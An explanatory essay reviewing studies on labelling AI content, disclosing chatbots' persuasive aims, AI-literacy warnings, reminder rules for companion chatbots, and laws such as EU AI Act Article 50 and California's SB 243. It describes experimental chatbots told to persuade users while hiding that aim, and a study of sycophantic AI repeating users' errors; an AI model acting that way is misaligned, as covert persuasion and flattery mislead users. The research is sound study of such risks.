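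Labels seem to work better on pictures than on written arguments. In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images lowered belief in the implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This makes sense, because a picture of a flooded street is evidence of a flood only if someone photographed it, whereas the quality of an argument for paying student athletes doesn't depend on who wrote it.

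### The same chatbot, introduced as a human or an AI

The source might matter more in a conversation. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, or another belief that most experts reject. Participants then chatted with GPT-4o, which used facts to argue against the belief. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". They also varied whether the model wrote in a humanlike style.

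Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points out of 100, and confidence in the other beliefs fell by 5. Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference. This fits the ten-country study, in which people didn't trust a more humanlike chatbot any more than a less humanlike one.

The word "expert" doesn't necessarily mean a human. In their comments afterwards, 45% of the people in that group clearly took their partner for a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Belief change didn't differ significantly between those who thought they had talked to a human and those who suspected an AI.

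Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, a study of 554 people who had negative attitudes towards the COVID-19 vaccine. Claude Sonnet 4 argued against a COVID-19 conspiracy theory that each participant believed. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points when the researchers introduced the model as an AI, and by about 13 when they introduced it as a person, such as a journalist in training. Confidence hardly changed in a control group that talked about the fire service.

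The gap between the labels may be exaggerated. The researchers left out 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, about a third of that group, and the people who remained may have been more trusting in general. If those 87 had reacted like the people with the AI label, the gap would shrink from 5.9 points to about 4:

5.9 × 182 / (182 + 87) ≈ 4.0

Some difference may well remain. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people care more about the source when the subject is their health and may have become warier of AI since the earlier study. If so, a label can work as intended and still leave users worse off, because in this study it weakened the correction of a false belief.

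A label may also affect how much people confide. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment by Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues in which 22 people talked to two chatbots with the same script. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as Sam, a human research assistant. Both chatbots asked about subjects such as work, health and personal goals.

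People wrote longer answers to Sam and found talking to him more comforting, although they rated D12 slightly friendlier. Most of them suspected that Sam was also a chatbot. Laban concludes that the introduction alone changed their behaviour, even if they didn't believe it. But someone who is 80% sure that Sam is a chatbot still has a reason to give him a proper answer, in case he isn't. The study is also very small, about the same size as the 1994 politeness experiment that later failed to replicate.

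### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared two kinds of disclosure. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults chatted with a version of GPT-5.6 that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no disclosure, and a second saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat. A third saw the same label and also read the chatbot's instructions to persuade them with facts and hide that aim.

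| Disclosure | Average rise in support for the policy, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label had practically no effect, although 98% of the people who saw it remembered it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that people learned nothing new from it, since 98% to 99% of every group knew they had talked to a chatbot. Even if the label had completely protected the other 2%, the average would have fallen by only about 0.25 points (12.6 × 0.02).

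This can't explain Gallegos and colleagues' result, because most people in their unlabelled group didn't think an AI had written the message. A better explanation for both results is that people don't see machine authorship as a good reason to reject an argument.

Learning that a chatbot has hidden instructions to win them over gives people a better reason to discount its claims, as the buyer can in Pulford and colleagues' used-car example. So the disclosure that worked left people's social habits in place and gave them the information they needed to use a suitable one.

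People who had read the chatbot's instructions found it more manipulative, argued against it more, and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. But the experiment can't show which part of the disclosure mattered. The order to hide the aim may have put people off more than the aim itself, and many real campaigns wouldn't give such an order. People might also stop paying attention after seeing many such notices. A dishonest campaign could lie about its aims, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want these disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

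### Warnings and training

A general warning may help even if nobody discloses what a particular chatbot is for. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed politics with GPT-4.1 or Grok 4.5, which tried to change their views. Some first read that developers or users can prompt language models to persuade, and that models may present information selectively.

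Orchinik and Rand report that warnings reduced persuasion by 48%, with a plausible range from 37% to 60%. Measured in points, the reduction was only about a quarter, because warnings reduced the shift by an average of 2.1 points and the average shift without a warning was 8.4. The two calculations weight the topics differently, so the 48% is only a rough figure. Telling people which side the chatbot would take didn't significantly add to the general warning's effect. Neither warning significantly lowered people's trust in AI overall.

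Warnings can also make people resist accurate corrections. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had GPT-4.1 correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans, such as the idea that a government's budget works like a household's. Before the chat, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning reduced the correction's effect by 28%. Among people who had firmly held a misconception, 34% of those who saw no warning completely changed their minds, compared with 22% of those who saw the strongest one.

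Democrats and Republicans read opposite warnings about the same model, and both groups became harder to correct. A warning can therefore make people hold on to mistaken beliefs as well as correct ones, even if the warning is inaccurate.

Suppose a chatbot is right nine times out of ten, and that moving someone towards a truth does as much good as moving them towards an error does harm. A warning that halves the effect of every argument would then prevent nine times as much good as harm. A useful warning should reduce the influence of false claims more than that of true ones. Researchers could test whether a warning does this by having chatbots argue for true and false claims, with and without the warning.

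Training takes longer than a warning but can teach people what to do. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) studied people solving problems with an AI and found that their mistakes carried over into its advice, which made both the advice and their final results worse. Training users in how AI works and how to write prompts made the AI less likely to copy their wrong rankings directly, but didn't stop their mistakes from carrying over. The researchers conclude that training users may not be enough, and that the systems need to change too.

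In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), middle-school students used a language model for science problems. Those who had attended a short workshop were less willing to accept prompts that left out necessary information, and they asked more follow-up questions. But overall they were only slightly better than other students at telling complete prompts from incomplete ones.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a lesson in which people played the part of a language model going through training. Afterwards, they rated their own understanding of AI higher than a control group rated its own (Cohen's d of about 0.6). Self-ratings can't show whether they had become better at judging a chatbot's answers, and people who overestimate their understanding might check those answers less.

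Cues next to an individual answer, like the hedges in Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, may be more useful than a lesson beforehand.

### What the laws require

A law can require a company to tell users something, or it can require the company to change how its system behaves. Most recent rules on chatbots do at least the first:

| Rule | What the company must tell users | What else the system or company must do |
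|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | That they are dealing with an AI, by the start of the first interaction, unless this is obvious | Nothing under this provision |
| New York's companion chatbot law | At least every three hours, that the chatbot isn't human and can't feel human emotion | Have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts |
| California's SB 243 | For minors, that the chatbot is an AI, with regular reminders of this and to take a break | Have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and keep sexually explicit material from minors |
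| China's draft measures of December 2025 | That they are dealing with an AI, with a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use | Not aim to make users dependent, and have a person take over if a user talks of suicide |

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. It requires the provider, usually the company that offers the chatbot under its own name, to make sure people are told they are talking to a machine. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 50 AI Act*, the provider doesn't have to do this if it is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". If nearly everyone recognizes a chatbot without a label, as in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, this exception could cover many products. The European Commission's guidelines on the question aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

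Other parts of Article 50 cover deepfakes, emotion recognition and machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026), systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the rules on marks. Other articles of the AI Act ban some practices, but Article 50 is about informing people.

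Article 50 doesn't require a chatbot's operator to disclose the chatbot's purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's separate rules on political advertising, under which an advertisement must name its sponsor. Those rules don't currently cover chatbots.

California's SB 243 applies to companion chatbots, which respond in a humanlike way and can meet a user's social needs. Most of its duties took effect on 1 January 2026, and annual reporting begins on 1 July 2027, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. Operators must tell adults that the chatbot is a machine only if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human.

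According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243*, an earlier draft of the law would have required reminders every three hours for all users. It would also have made companies take steps to stop chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. The final law has no rule on rewards and requires regular reminders only for minors. In July 2026, the same committee considered a follow-up bill on children's safety, which the state Senate had passed by 39 votes to 0 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119*, 2026).

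China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, proposed in draft measures that companies should watch for signs of emotional dependence and step in when they find them. This could help users whom a notice wouldn't, but it would require companies to monitor people's emotions closely.

Data & Society's *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* criticizes US state laws for focusing on notices. The research institute argues that most users already know they aren't talking to a human, and that the laws usually place few limits on chatbot design except to protect minors. Some state officials also see the product, rather than its users, as the problem. Tech Policy Press reported in October 2026 that eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI, alleging that it presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not.

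### Can reminders hurt lonely users?

In an opinion paper published in February 2026, Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, argue that regularly reminding people they are talking to a chatbot may fail or even do harm. UW-Milwaukee summarizes the paper in *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*.

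They first argue that people who feel close to a chatbot generally know it is a machine and become attached anyway. Weizenbaum's secretary may be an early example.

They also argue that reminders could strengthen attachment. People may confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip, and confiding tends to make people feel closer. This seems to conflict with Warren-Smith and colleagues' experiment, in which people disclosed more to "Sam", but those conversations were about fairly ordinary subjects. A person might talk more freely about work with a human and still prefer to tell a machine about something shameful.

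The most serious concern is that reminding isolated people that their AI companion isn't real could distress them and make them feel even more alone. In *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo warns that such reminders could increase the risk of suicidal thoughts in vulnerable users. The evidence for this risk comes from individual cases, which can't show how often suicidal thoughts follow reminders or whether the reminders cause them.

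Supporters of the laws expect people to become less dependent on a chatbot if they are regularly reminded that it can't feel human emotion. They could reply to the first argument that people who already know this may not keep it in mind three hours into an absorbing conversation. Some children may also be less sure than adults about what a chatbot is. A reminder to take a break may help by interrupting the conversation, even if the user learns nothing new.

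Laestadius and Campos-Castillo agree with the other side that reminders can be useful in some situations, and they want research on wording and timing. For example, a reminder might do little harm to someone asking for a recipe but hurt someone describing their loneliness. A law that requires a reminder every three hours doesn't distinguish between these situations.

Neither side cites a trial of these reminders with people who use companion chatbots. Researchers could randomly assign adult users to receive a reminder that the chatbot isn't human, a suggestion to take a break, or no message, then track their loneliness and chatbot use for several months. Comparing the first two groups would show whether saying the chatbot isn't human helps more than suggesting a break. The researchers would need to exclude people at high risk and have support ready for anyone who became distressed, so they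 might learn little about the users both sides worry about most.
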